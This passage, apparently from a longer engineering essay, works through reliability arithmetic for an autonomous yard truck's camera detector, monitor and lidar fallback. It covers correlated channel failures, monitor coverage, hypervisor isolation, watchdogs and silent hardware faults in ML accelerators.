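Kläs and colleagues concede that q can rarely be estimated from statistics alone, so they ask for expert estimates pessimistic enough to suit the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, only about one such estimate in 10,000 should be wrong, and it is hard to see what track record could support that. To estimate g, the makers can measure how reliably a position check or rain gauge works, but someone still has to judge what share of out-of-scope demands such sensors could ever recognise.

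Structured methods can at least make these judgements more careful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to reduce overconfidence. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, each expert revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For the truck, the experts could start from weather records and the yard's delivery logs.

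The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The ranges are invented, and they are wider for inputs with weaker evidence.

| Input | Basis | Range tried | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unflagged misses within the scope | Measured | 0.0006 (raw rate) to 0.00097 (upper bound) | 0.0008 to 0.0012 |
| Out-of-scope demands, q | Mostly judgement | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0010 to 0.0030 |
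| Share of out-of-scope demands detected, g | Part measured, part judgement | 0.95 down to 0 | 0.0010 to 0.0020 |
| People missing from the labels, w | Measurable, but often assumed | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0012 to 0.011 |

With the makers' values, unflagged misses account for more than 80% of the total, which suggests improving the detector or monitor first. However, the total is much more sensitive to plausible mistakes in the other inputs. Incomplete labels could raise it roughly tenfold, and checking a sample of recordings for missing labels costs much less than staging thousands more encounters.

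The truck meets 50 demands a year, so a q of 0.001 means one out-of-scope demand in 20 years. Suppose the design domain excludes snow, but the yard has a week of snow each winter and the truck keeps running through it. About one demand a year would then be out of scope, raising q to 0.02 and the total to about 0.005. Raising g from 0.80 to 0.95, perhaps with a firm rule to park the truck when it snows, would bring the total back down to about 0.002, which extra testing in dry weather could not do.

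The lidar channel must catch about 93% of the remaining cases to reduce the total from 0.0012 to the 0.00008 allotted to such failures. If the truck runs in snow, the channel must catch more than 98%, and most of those cases would occur while snowflakes are reflecting the lidar's laser light.

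## Checking whether the safety channels fail together

The yard truck's detector and monitor leave about 0.0012 dangerous failures per demand for the lidar channel to catch. Suppose its makers test the lidar channel alone in ordinary staged crossings and find that it fails to stop the truck for 1% of people (an invented figure, like the truck's others). If the lidar channel failed just as often when the detector and monitor had already failed, the combined rate would be 0.0012 × 0.01 = 0.000012, or 1.2 in 100,000, about eight times better than the target of 1 in 10,000.

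The multiplication is valid only if the lidar detects the people the camera missed as reliably as it detects everyone else. It may not, because someone crouching beside a trailer in dark, wet clothing is hard to see in a camera image and also reflects little laser light.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

In the 1980s, software engineers had separate teams write programs for the same task and found that the programs did not fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises the explanation that followed. Some demands are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

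Littlewood and Miller put this into a formula in 1989:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA is the difficulty of a demand for channel A, meaning the probability that a channel developed using the same process as A would fail on it, and θB is the corresponding probability for channel B. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of θA × θB over all demands minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels.

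Suppose half of all demands occur in dry weather and half in wet weather. Each channel fails on 1% of demands overall, and within each kind of weather the channels fail independently of each other.

| | Dry | Wet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel A fails | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Channel B fails, if wet weather is also hard for it | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Channel B fails, if dry weather is hard for it instead | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

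Multiplying the averages gives 0.0001 whichever channel B the designers choose. If both channels fail more often in the wet, the true probability that both fail is ½ × 0.001² + ½ × 0.019² = 0.000181, so the covariance is +0.000081. If their weaknesses are opposite, the true probability is 0.001 × 0.019 = 0.000019, and the covariance is −0.000081. Two channels can therefore fail together less often than independent channels would, if their designers manage to give them different weaknesses.

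The error grows when the hard demands are rare. If each channel fails on 10% of demands in fog and never otherwise, and fog accounts for 10% of demands, each still fails on 1% of demands overall. But both fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, ten times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a range of possible dependence, from two channels that never fail together to two where every failure of the better channel is also a failure of the worse one. Independence is a single point in between. For the truck, the probability that both channels fail together could be anywhere from zero to 0.0012, twelve times the target. The lidar's 1% failure rate does not show where in that range the truck lies.

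### Separately trained networks still share errors

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the common hope that separately trained neural networks will make different mistakes. They trained pairs of simple image classifiers on handwritten letters and small colour photographs, and varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method of setting initial weights. They then measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks err on exactly the same images.

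With shared training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. A different architecture or different initial weights made almost no difference.

For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximation:

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

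If each network fails with probability p = 0.01 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.6, both fail together with a probability of about 0.006, compared with 0.0001 if the failures were independent. The second network then catches only about 40% of the first one's failures, though its own accuracy is 99%.

Difficulty explains only part of this correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. Even in the most uncertain group, the correlation was around 0.25. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, the errors coincided almost perfectly. Wrong labels might account for part of that, since two good networks that confidently give the same answer may both be right even when it is marked wrong.

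Training can also discourage shared errors directly, by penalising networks for making the same mistake. In preliminary experiments this reduced the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit worked better than separate training, but the errors still could not be treated as independent. A camera and a lidar differ much more than these toy views of one object do. The truck's makers therefore have good reason to use both kinds of sensor, but they still have to measure how often both fail together.

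### A better controller can make the vehicle less safe

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that a checker's coverage depends on which errors the checked component makes, so coverage is not a property of the checker alone. Engineers who distrust duplicate programs often accept a checker without much question because it looks so unlike the component it checks, but that difference does not justify their confidence when they calculate reliability.

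Their analysis also reveals an easy mistake in averaging a monitor's coverage, which is to weight each operating condition by its share of demands instead of its share of the detector's misses. Suppose the truck's monitor catches 90% of the detector's misses by day and 40% at dusk, and 10% of demands occur at dusk. Weighting by demands gives an average coverage of 85%, but if half of the misses happen at dusk, the monitor catches only 65% of them.

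An improvement to the main component can therefore reduce its monitor's coverage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car, and they saved it at five stages of its training. A separate monitor used lidar and fixed rules to detect obstacles and brake, much like the yard truck's fallback channel.

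Terrosi and colleagues built 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 trips with four levels of traffic and making four random variations of each combination. Each version of the network first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that this braking prevented.

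These are the results with twice the standard number of vehicles on the road:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, whole vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 26%, but the whole vehicle crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. At the other three traffic levels, the vehicle was also 4% to 14% less safe at stage 5 than at stage 2.

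An assessor who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. It also left out crashes that false alarms might cause, because the monitor could not brake earlier in a run. Even so, one counterexample is enough to refute an argument that assumes constant coverage. After retraining the detector, the truck's makers would have to retest the lidar channel as well as the monitor.

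### A channel simple enough to be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is legitimate. It grew out of Littlewood's work in the early 1990s assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems could shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so its makers had to show that it failed on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might plausibly believe its design had no faults.

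Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it would never fail dangerously however long it operated. They set aside random hardware failures, which engineers can add separately. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one, either of which can make the system safe. Their derivation has four steps:

1. The system survives a demand if A works, and it also survives if B is perfect. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
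2. An imperfect B might still work on most demands, but Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that. They assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives an upper bound: P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about the whole channel, and it is the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect does not reveal whether the next demand will defeat A. For known values of the two probabilities, the events are therefore independent, and the bound becomes P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).
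4. In reality, nobody knows the two probabilities, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor will wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. The assessor therefore sets aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assumes that the system always fails if such a fault exists.

The result is:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

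An ordinary pair of channels differs at step 3. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One holds a ball for every demand that could occur, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program that B's developers might have written, and the ball is black if the program is imperfect. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. An ordinary pair, described by two failure rates, has only one urn because both channels face the same demand.

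Littlewood and Rushby suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection. The bound is then 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. If the figures for both channels improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about 1 in 100,000 because C now makes up almost all of it. British assessors commonly reject a claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby treat C as a way to build that caution into the calculation.

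Each term needs its own kind of evidence. Random tests that match real use can support a failure probability for A down to about 1 in 10,000. The evidence for B is mainly analysis, such as a proof that the code meets its specification, together with a check that the specification captures what safety requires. Littlewood and Rushby think probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. A single dangerous failure in B's tests invalidates the claim, and the makers then have to replace the channel.

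A long run of successful tests is weaker evidence of perfection than it seems, because a channel with a tiny failure probability would probably pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some very small limit ε. If pB is now the probability that B fails to meet this standard, the bound for known probabilities becomes:

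P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + P(A fails) × pB

For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in that time. A yard truck with 50 demands a year for ten years would need an ε of about 2 in 100,000 for the same assurance. The ε term would then account for as much as a fifth of the truck's target.

### Monitors and false activations

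Many systems have no second channel that can do the main channel's job. Instead, a monitor watches an operational channel that runs all the time. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their bound to this monitored architecture by using rates:

rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ M₁ + (failure rate of the operational channel) × P(monitor is imperfect)

M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the operational channel and the monitor share, such as a sensor. If the operational channel behaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying these gives one undetected failure in a million hours. A modest claim about the monitor can therefore be very valuable, provided M₁ is small.

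False activations need a separate calculation:

rate of false activations ≤ M₂ + (false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor) × P(monitor is imperfect in this respect)

Here M₂ covers false alarms from shared parts. When an operational channel is paired with a monitor, only the monitor can raise false alarms, but in a two-channel system like Sizewell B's, either channel can cause an unnecessary shutdown, so their false activations add up. Both arrangements have many more opportunities for a false activation than for a missed demand. For example, people step into the truck's path 50 times a year, but the lidar channel can brake unnecessarily at any moment of the working year.

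Littlewood and Rushby judge whether a monitor is worth having by multiplying the rate of each type of failure by the loss it causes and adding the results. A fairly ordinary monitor will do if its alarm only sends a pilot to a checklist, but false alarms have to be extremely rare if the alarm triggers a drastic automatic response.

A monitor can do harm even when its code works as specified, if the specification relies on a poor sign of a fault. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

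The other incident involved an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the independent warning depend on the computers it was meant to back up.

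The truck's designers could easily make the same mistake. Because the lidar rules stop the truck unnecessarily near trailers, the designers might make it ignore the lidar whenever the camera detector identifies the object ahead as a trailer. If the detector then misclassifies a person beside a trailer as part of the trailer, that error also switches off the lidar fallback.

### Stop logic and lidar sensing

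The truck's lidar channel looks like a good candidate for B. Its fixed rule, which takes only a few lines, is to brake if something is closer than the stopping distance. Engineers can specify such logic completely and prove that the code follows it.

But the logic receives lidar measurements, not the positions of people. Whether a measurement corresponds to a real person depends on the clothing, the angle, the weather and the state of the lens, so it changes from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Rushby say that the quality of any property a monitor infers from sensors is a matter of "reliability, not perfection". Step 3 of their derivation fails here because whether the lidar fails depends on the particular demand and is not a fixed property of the channel, and the lidar may fail on the same demands as the camera.

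*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit in designing a verifiable monitor. It argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be simple enough to prove correct, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a monitor that counts snowflakes as obstacles will stop the car unnecessarily, but one that ignores scattered reflections may also ignore a motorcycle. A filter that can tell the two apart is complicated enough to be hard to prove correct.

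They solve this by leaving the filtering to the main controller, which selects lidar points and presents them as evidence that the road is clear. The monitor checks only that every point is far enough away and that the points cover the lane densely enough to leave no gap where an obstacle could be missed. In their test system, the monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and they proved the monitor correct by hand. In tests on a model car, the monitor let the car proceed through confetti simulating snow. It did not let the car proceed when they made the controller wrongly discard the points from plastic cables simulating fallen branches.

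This greatly reduces what engineers have to verify, but they must still trust the lidar unit. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an object narrower than the permitted gap between points can escape the check. The proof covers what the monitor does with the points it receives. No proof about the code can show that a lidar beam will return from a surface that reflects little light, such as a wet black coat.

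The truck's makers should therefore assess the stop logic and the sensing separately. If they judge that the stop logic has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, they may multiply 0.0012 by 0.01 to get 0.000012, then add an allowance for common causes. If the lidar fails to register 1% of people, multiplying gives the same number but is not justified.

### What the truck's lidar has to achieve

To meet the target of 1 in 10,000, the lidar channel must fail on fewer than about 8.5% of the cases that the other measures missed (0.0001 ÷ 0.00117, where 0.00117 is the unrounded form of 0.0012). This limit allocates the whole target to these failures. Subtracting the earlier reserve for shared parts lowers it to about 6.8%.

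The lidar fails on 1% of people in ordinary crossings, and its failure rate can be up to 8.5 times higher on the hard cases before the truck misses its target. This margin is narrow in terms of correlation, because at these failure rates a correlation of just 0.026 between the lidar's failures and those of the other measures would use up all the failures the target allows.

The makers have some direct evidence from the 20,000 test encounters. The detector and the monitor both missed 12 people, and the lidar channel stopped the truck for all 12. With no failures in 12 cases, the 95% upper bound on the lidar channel's failure rate in these cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. The channel could therefore still fail in one such case in five, which would be far too often. To show that the rate is below 8.5%, the makers need 34 such cases without a failure, or 43 to meet the stricter limit of 6.8%.

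At 12 cases per 20,000 encounters, collecting 34 of them would take about 57,000 encounters. Testing the truck as a whole takes fewer. Because the lidar stopped the truck in all 12 cases, the complete truck had no dangerous failures in 20,000 encounters, which gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. The 30,000 failure-free encounters calculated earlier would lower the bound to the target.

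| Evidence, for demands within the operational design domain | Upper bound on the truck's failure probability | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on unflagged misses × lidar bound from 12 cases | 2.1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 20,000 encounters with the whole truck, no failures | 1.5 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 encounters with the whole truck, no failures | 1.0 in 10,000 | 95% |
| Bound on unflagged misses × lidar bound from 34 cases | 0.8 in 10,000 | 90% |

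As with the detector and monitor, counting failures directly gives a tighter bound than multiplying two separate bounds from the same data.

A truck that meets the target could still fail the direct test, though. If its true failure probability were 1.2 in 100,000, it would have about a 70% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 6 in 100,000, which still meets the target, the chance would be only 17%.

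None of these encounters took place outside the design domain. The makers estimated earlier that undetected out-of-scope use contributes 2 in 10,000, which is twice the whole target. Even if nothing else went wrong, the lidar would have to catch more than half of those cases to meet the target. The 8.5% limit assumes that the lidar performs as well in a snowstorm as it did in the test, so the makers need either lidar trials in such weather or a more reliable way of keeping the truck parked in it.

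### When the evidence is a belief about independence

Assessors sometimes try to avoid the problem by being cautious about each channel. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe discussions with engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels, multiplied them to reach the required 1 in a million, and argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for some dependence. But nobody had worked out how much pessimism was enough.

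Littlewood and Povyakalo ask the assessor for one more number, the doubt d that the channels are no worse than independent. If d is 0.1, the assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than the product suggests. In the remaining 10%, the calculation assumes the worst, namely that the pair is only as good as its better channel:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B fails) × (1 − d) + P(A fails) × d

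Here A is the better channel. For the truck, with 0.0012 and 0.01, the result stays within the target only if d is at most about 7%. The makers would have to be 93% sure that people the camera misses are no harder than average for the lidar to detect, which would be hard to defend given what is known about dark clothing.

Failure-free tests of the whole system make this belief less important. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the assessor's doubt, d, is 0.1. The bound starts at about 1 in 10,000 and falls to about 2 in 100,000 after 2,000 demands without a system failure. The belief still matters a great deal for more ambitious claims. If the channels fail on 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands, supporting a claim of 1 system failure in a million demands takes 43,667 failure-free demands when d is 0.1, but only 1,055 when d is 0.01.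 Because a smaller d removes so much testing, the assessor's justification for it deserves close scrutiny. The method also assumes that the two channels' failure probabilities are known, and it gives an average over the assessor's beliefs instead of a 95% bound.

### When separate evidence helps

For cars, engineers have a strong incentive to test the parts separately. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that demonstrating better-than-human perception directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of more than a trillion euros. With two independent channels, about 52 million images would be enough. But with a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels' errors, the requirement rises to about 37 billion, and proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce field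 testing and found none that could fully replace it.

The yard truck is in a better position because its target is less demanding and its makers can stage encounters. Testing the channels separately can still save them work if they choose the right cases. With little effort, they could run the detector and monitor on a large stock of camera recordings and pick out the people both missed. They could then recreate those cases in front of the lidar, with the same clothing, posture and weather. Recreating 34 cases would take far less work than staging 10,000 more encounters with the whole truck.

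The saving depends on how faithfully the recreated cases represent those in which the detector misses a person and the monitor doesn't flag the miss. Testing 34 versions of the same crouching worker would count as little more than one case. Sorting the cases by cause helps. If 9 of the 12 unflagged misses came from low sun in the camera lens, the makers have a physical reason to expect the lidar to work normally in those cases. If the other 3 involved dark, wet clothing, the makers should concentrate the lidar tests on that.

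Other separate tests add much less. Ten thousand more ordinary crossings with the lidar alone would measure its 1% failure rate precisely, but would not show how it performs on the people the camera misses. Covering the camera and checking that the lidar still stops the truck has the same weakness, because the covered camera misses ordinary people instead of hard-to-detect ones. Popov and Strigini make a similar distinction for deliberately introduced faults. Bombarding a computer with extra radiation can give a fair estimate of its protection against cosmic rays, because the artificial faults resemble the natural ones. Inserting artificial bugs into a program gives no such assurance, because the real bugs may be quite different.

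## Adding the failures of the shared edge hardware

The calculation for the yard truck has so far assumed that its computer works. The detector, the monitor and the lidar rules are separate programs, but they run on one small computer, so a single fault in it can stop all three. Such faults belong in the common-cause term C. The makers have not yet estimated how likely these faults are and have only reserved 2 in 100,000 for all shared parts.

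| Shared part | How it can defeat the detector, monitor and lidar rules together |
| --- | --- |
| Processor | It locks up, and all three programs stop. |
| Memory | One program floods it with requests and delays the others, or an error corrupts data that they all use. |
| Power supply | A dip in voltage resets the computer and both sensors. |
| Clock | It stops, or it drifts so that old measurements look fresh. |
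| Sensors | Camera and lidar sit behind one window, and mud covers it. |
| Operating system | A faulty driver blocks every program. |
| Cooling | A fan fails, the chip slows down to protect itself, and every response comes late. |

A complete loss of power is the easiest of these to make safe. If springs apply the brakes and electricity holds them off, the truck stops when the power fails. It is much harder to protect against a computer that still has power but has frozen, slowed down or started producing wrong answers.

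### What a hypervisor isolates

A hypervisor can give each partition its own processor cores, memory areas and devices. If Linux crashes in the partition that runs the camera detector, the lidar rules in another partition can keep running. But the partitions usually share the route to the memory chips.

In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) ran a set of automotive test programs on one core of a four-core chip while a second partition used the other three cores to write to memory continuously. The worst-affected program ran up to 2.3 times slower, even though the hypervisor kept the partitions' data apart. With the same slowdown, lidar processing that normally takes 50 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle would take 115 milliseconds and miss every deadline.

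Their remedy gives each partition a budget of memory accesses for each period of a few microseconds. A hardware counter tracks the accesses, and the hypervisor pauses any core that exceeds its budget until the next period. Strict budgets for the interfering partition eliminated the slowdown. The bookkeeping reduced performance by less than 1% with periods of 10 microseconds or more.

However, the restricted partition does less work. On the truck, that would be the one running the camera detector, and if it runs slower, it may detect people too late. The makers therefore have to set the budgets first and then test the detector under them.

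No hypervisor protects against a failure of the chip, its power supply or its clock, or against a serious fault in the hypervisor itself. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues state in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* that their design stays safe only as long as the hypervisor and the safety-critical partition remain sound.

### The Simplex implementation of Nesti and colleagues

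Nesti and colleagues implemented that design in two working machines, the inverted pendulum and the rover. Both used a chip from the family that Oliveira and colleagues tested, AMD's Zynq UltraScale+. A hypervisor called CLARE divided the chip into a "rich" partition for the neural network and a "safe" partition for the safety monitor and the backup controller. Only the safe partition could operate the motors. It sent measurements to the network, read the network's latest command from shared memory and determined whether to use it.

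For the pendulum, the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and made two checks. It calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. It also checked that the network's latest command was fresh, and transferred control to the backup if a command was late or missing. After a transfer caused by instability, the network regained control only when the index had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth.

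The rover's monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around the vehicle. The backup limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

| Test | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Hard push on the pendulum | The backup took over and restored the balance, and the network then resumed. |
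| Rover driven at a wall near its top speed of 3 metres per second | The speed limits slowed it, and it stopped short of the wall. |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. |
| Network's speed range doubled, to imitate an attack | The backup limited the speed near walls, and the rover finished the course. |

Nesti and colleagues did not report a switching time for the pendulum, but they timed the steps over 10,000 samples. Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. The full exchange with the network, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the control period was 4 milliseconds.

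That worst case leaves a margin of only 0.6%, even though the network has just 769 parameters. At 250 control cycles a second, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation. Even if the samples were independent, they could not rule out a rate of 3 late commands in 10,000, or about one every 13 seconds. A late command should only activate the backup, but no experiment tested this by deliberately delaying one.

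Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the pendulum's monitor also had a gap. One bad command could in theory push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check, so a strict guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

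The experiments did not include a frozen partition, a hardware fault or a sensor fault. The networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, so the results don't cover accelerators, the specialised circuits that larger networks need. The rover's network and its backup used the same lidar, so one lidar fault could have given both wrong data. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes CLARE, which is another reason for independent tests of the isolation. The study gives no figure for the truck's hardware term.

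### Watchdogs and wrong answers that arrive on time

A watchdog is a timer that restarts the computer or applies the brakes unless the software regularly reports that it is running. It can miss a hang if the part of the software that sends these reports keeps running while the rest freezes. It can also fail at the same time as the processor if both depend on the same clock.

A watchdog also cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) fired protons at a board running an image classifier. The classifier labelled 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program kept running, and the system log and power readings looked normal.

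The sequence lasted 0.9 seconds and ended only because the experiment reloaded the accelerator on schedule, so nobody knows how long it would have continued. A truck moving at 5 metres per second would travel 4.5 metres in that time with its detector stuck on "no person".

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, produced similar failures by aiming single electromagnetic pulses at a small USB accelerator running one of three image classifiers. Depending on the classifier and the timing, 18% to 31% of pulses reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost nothing until someone reloaded the model, and the software interface reported no error. Another 12% to 40% made the device hang. Pulses also corrupted the model while the accelerator was idle, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough.

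The table compares these results with two earlier neutron-beam tests that Memon and colleagues summarise. A watchdog could have detected only the hangs and crashes.

| Test | Hangs and crashes | Wrong outputs without a crash | Share a watchdog could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memon and colleagues, protons | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Earlier neutron test, ResNet-50 classifier | 89 | 46 | 66% |
| Kučerák and colleagues, pulses during use | 199 | 237 | 46% |
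| Kučerák and colleagues, pulses before use | 114 | 250 | 31% |
| Earlier neutron test, hardened accelerator | 1 | 25 | 4% |

These shares are not directly comparable, because the tests defined and counted wrong outputs differently. Kučerák and colleagues also chose a spot on the chip where pulses often changed the output and seldom froze the device, so hangs may look rarer in their results than they would at other spots. Even so, a watchdog that catches 99% of hangs clearly catches less than 99% of all computer failures.

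A known-answer test can find many of the others. The truck's computer would regularly run the detector on a stored image of a person and stop the truck if the detector missed them. One image is too few, because in one of the corrupted states that Kučerák and colleagues examined, the network still gave its normal answer on about 23% of images. Five images would all pass only about 0.06% of the time if their results were independent. Slight corruption is harder to find, because it may change the answer for only one or two images in 500.

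### What memory error correction covers

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in each line of memory and detects two. In *Late Breaking Results*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) tested it by flipping random bits in two small vision transformers, a type of image network. Without correction, fewer than six wrong bits among about 180 million sharply reduced accuracy. With correction, the networks stayed accurate until about 1 bit in 100,000 was wrong, or roughly 1,800 bits.

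The truck's detector may be less fragile than those unprotected networks. Most of the damage to them came from one bit in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The detector's weights are quantised to 8-bit integers, which have no exponent.

Many edge boards lack error-correcting memory. The board that Memon and colleagues tested had none, because its single memory chip could not support it. Error correction also protects only stored data. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) reports that error correction in the processor's caches did much to protect the operating system and data handling, but that the accelerator's logic was the most vulnerable part.

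Faults in logic are also harder to imitate. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor and found that most of the resulting errors affected more than one bit. A developer who tests the detector by flipping one random bit at a time may therefore misjudge how it would fail.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues cite beam tests in which error correction reduced silent errors on graphics processors but could make the processors crash more often. The truck would benefit from fewer silent errors even with more processor crashes, provided that its watchdog detects the crash and applies the brakes.

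### A separate safety processor and separate sensors

The makers could run the lidar rules on a separate small processor. Suitable chips exist. The motor-control network that Scholz and colleagues describe runs on a microcontroller that meets ASIL D, the strictest automotive integrity level. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit for that level as one failure in 100 million hours. The rating covers only the chip, not the lidar's sensing.

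If the lidar channel has its own processor, a frozen main computer no longer disables it. The two processors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a fan, so the makers should separate those too, or at least make the brakes apply when any of them fails.

A backup that seldom has to act can also fail without anyone noticing. As an invented example, suppose the safety processor fails silently once in 100,000 working hours, the truck works 4,000 hours a year, and a technician tests the processor once a year. A failure then stays hidden for 2,000 hours on average, so the lidar channel is out of action for 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2% of the time. That is almost a quarter of the 8.5% failure share the truck can tolerate. Testing the channel at the start of each 10-hour working day reduces the 2% to 0.005%.

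The truck has separate sensors for its detector and its fallback channel, which is better than the rover's arrangement. But if they sit behind one window, the same mud or frost can block both. Mounting them apart helps against mud but not fog, so the calculation of how often the camera and lidar fail together still has to include fog.

### Late outputs and accelerator faults in the calculation

The detector's 40 misses came from tests on the truck's own computer, so they already include late detections. If the makers added a separate term for ordinary delays, they would count the late detections twice.

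These failures need a new term only for loads that the tests left out. In another invented case, the truck downloads software updates during 1 working hour in 1,000, and the extra memory traffic makes every response late. If the delay also affects the lidar rules, the truck fails on 1 demand in 1,000, ten times its target. If a memory budget keeps the lidar rules on time, harm also requires the lidar to miss the person, so at the lidar's ordinary failure rate of 1%, the term falls to 1 in 100,000. Allowing downloads only while the truck is parked would be simpler still.

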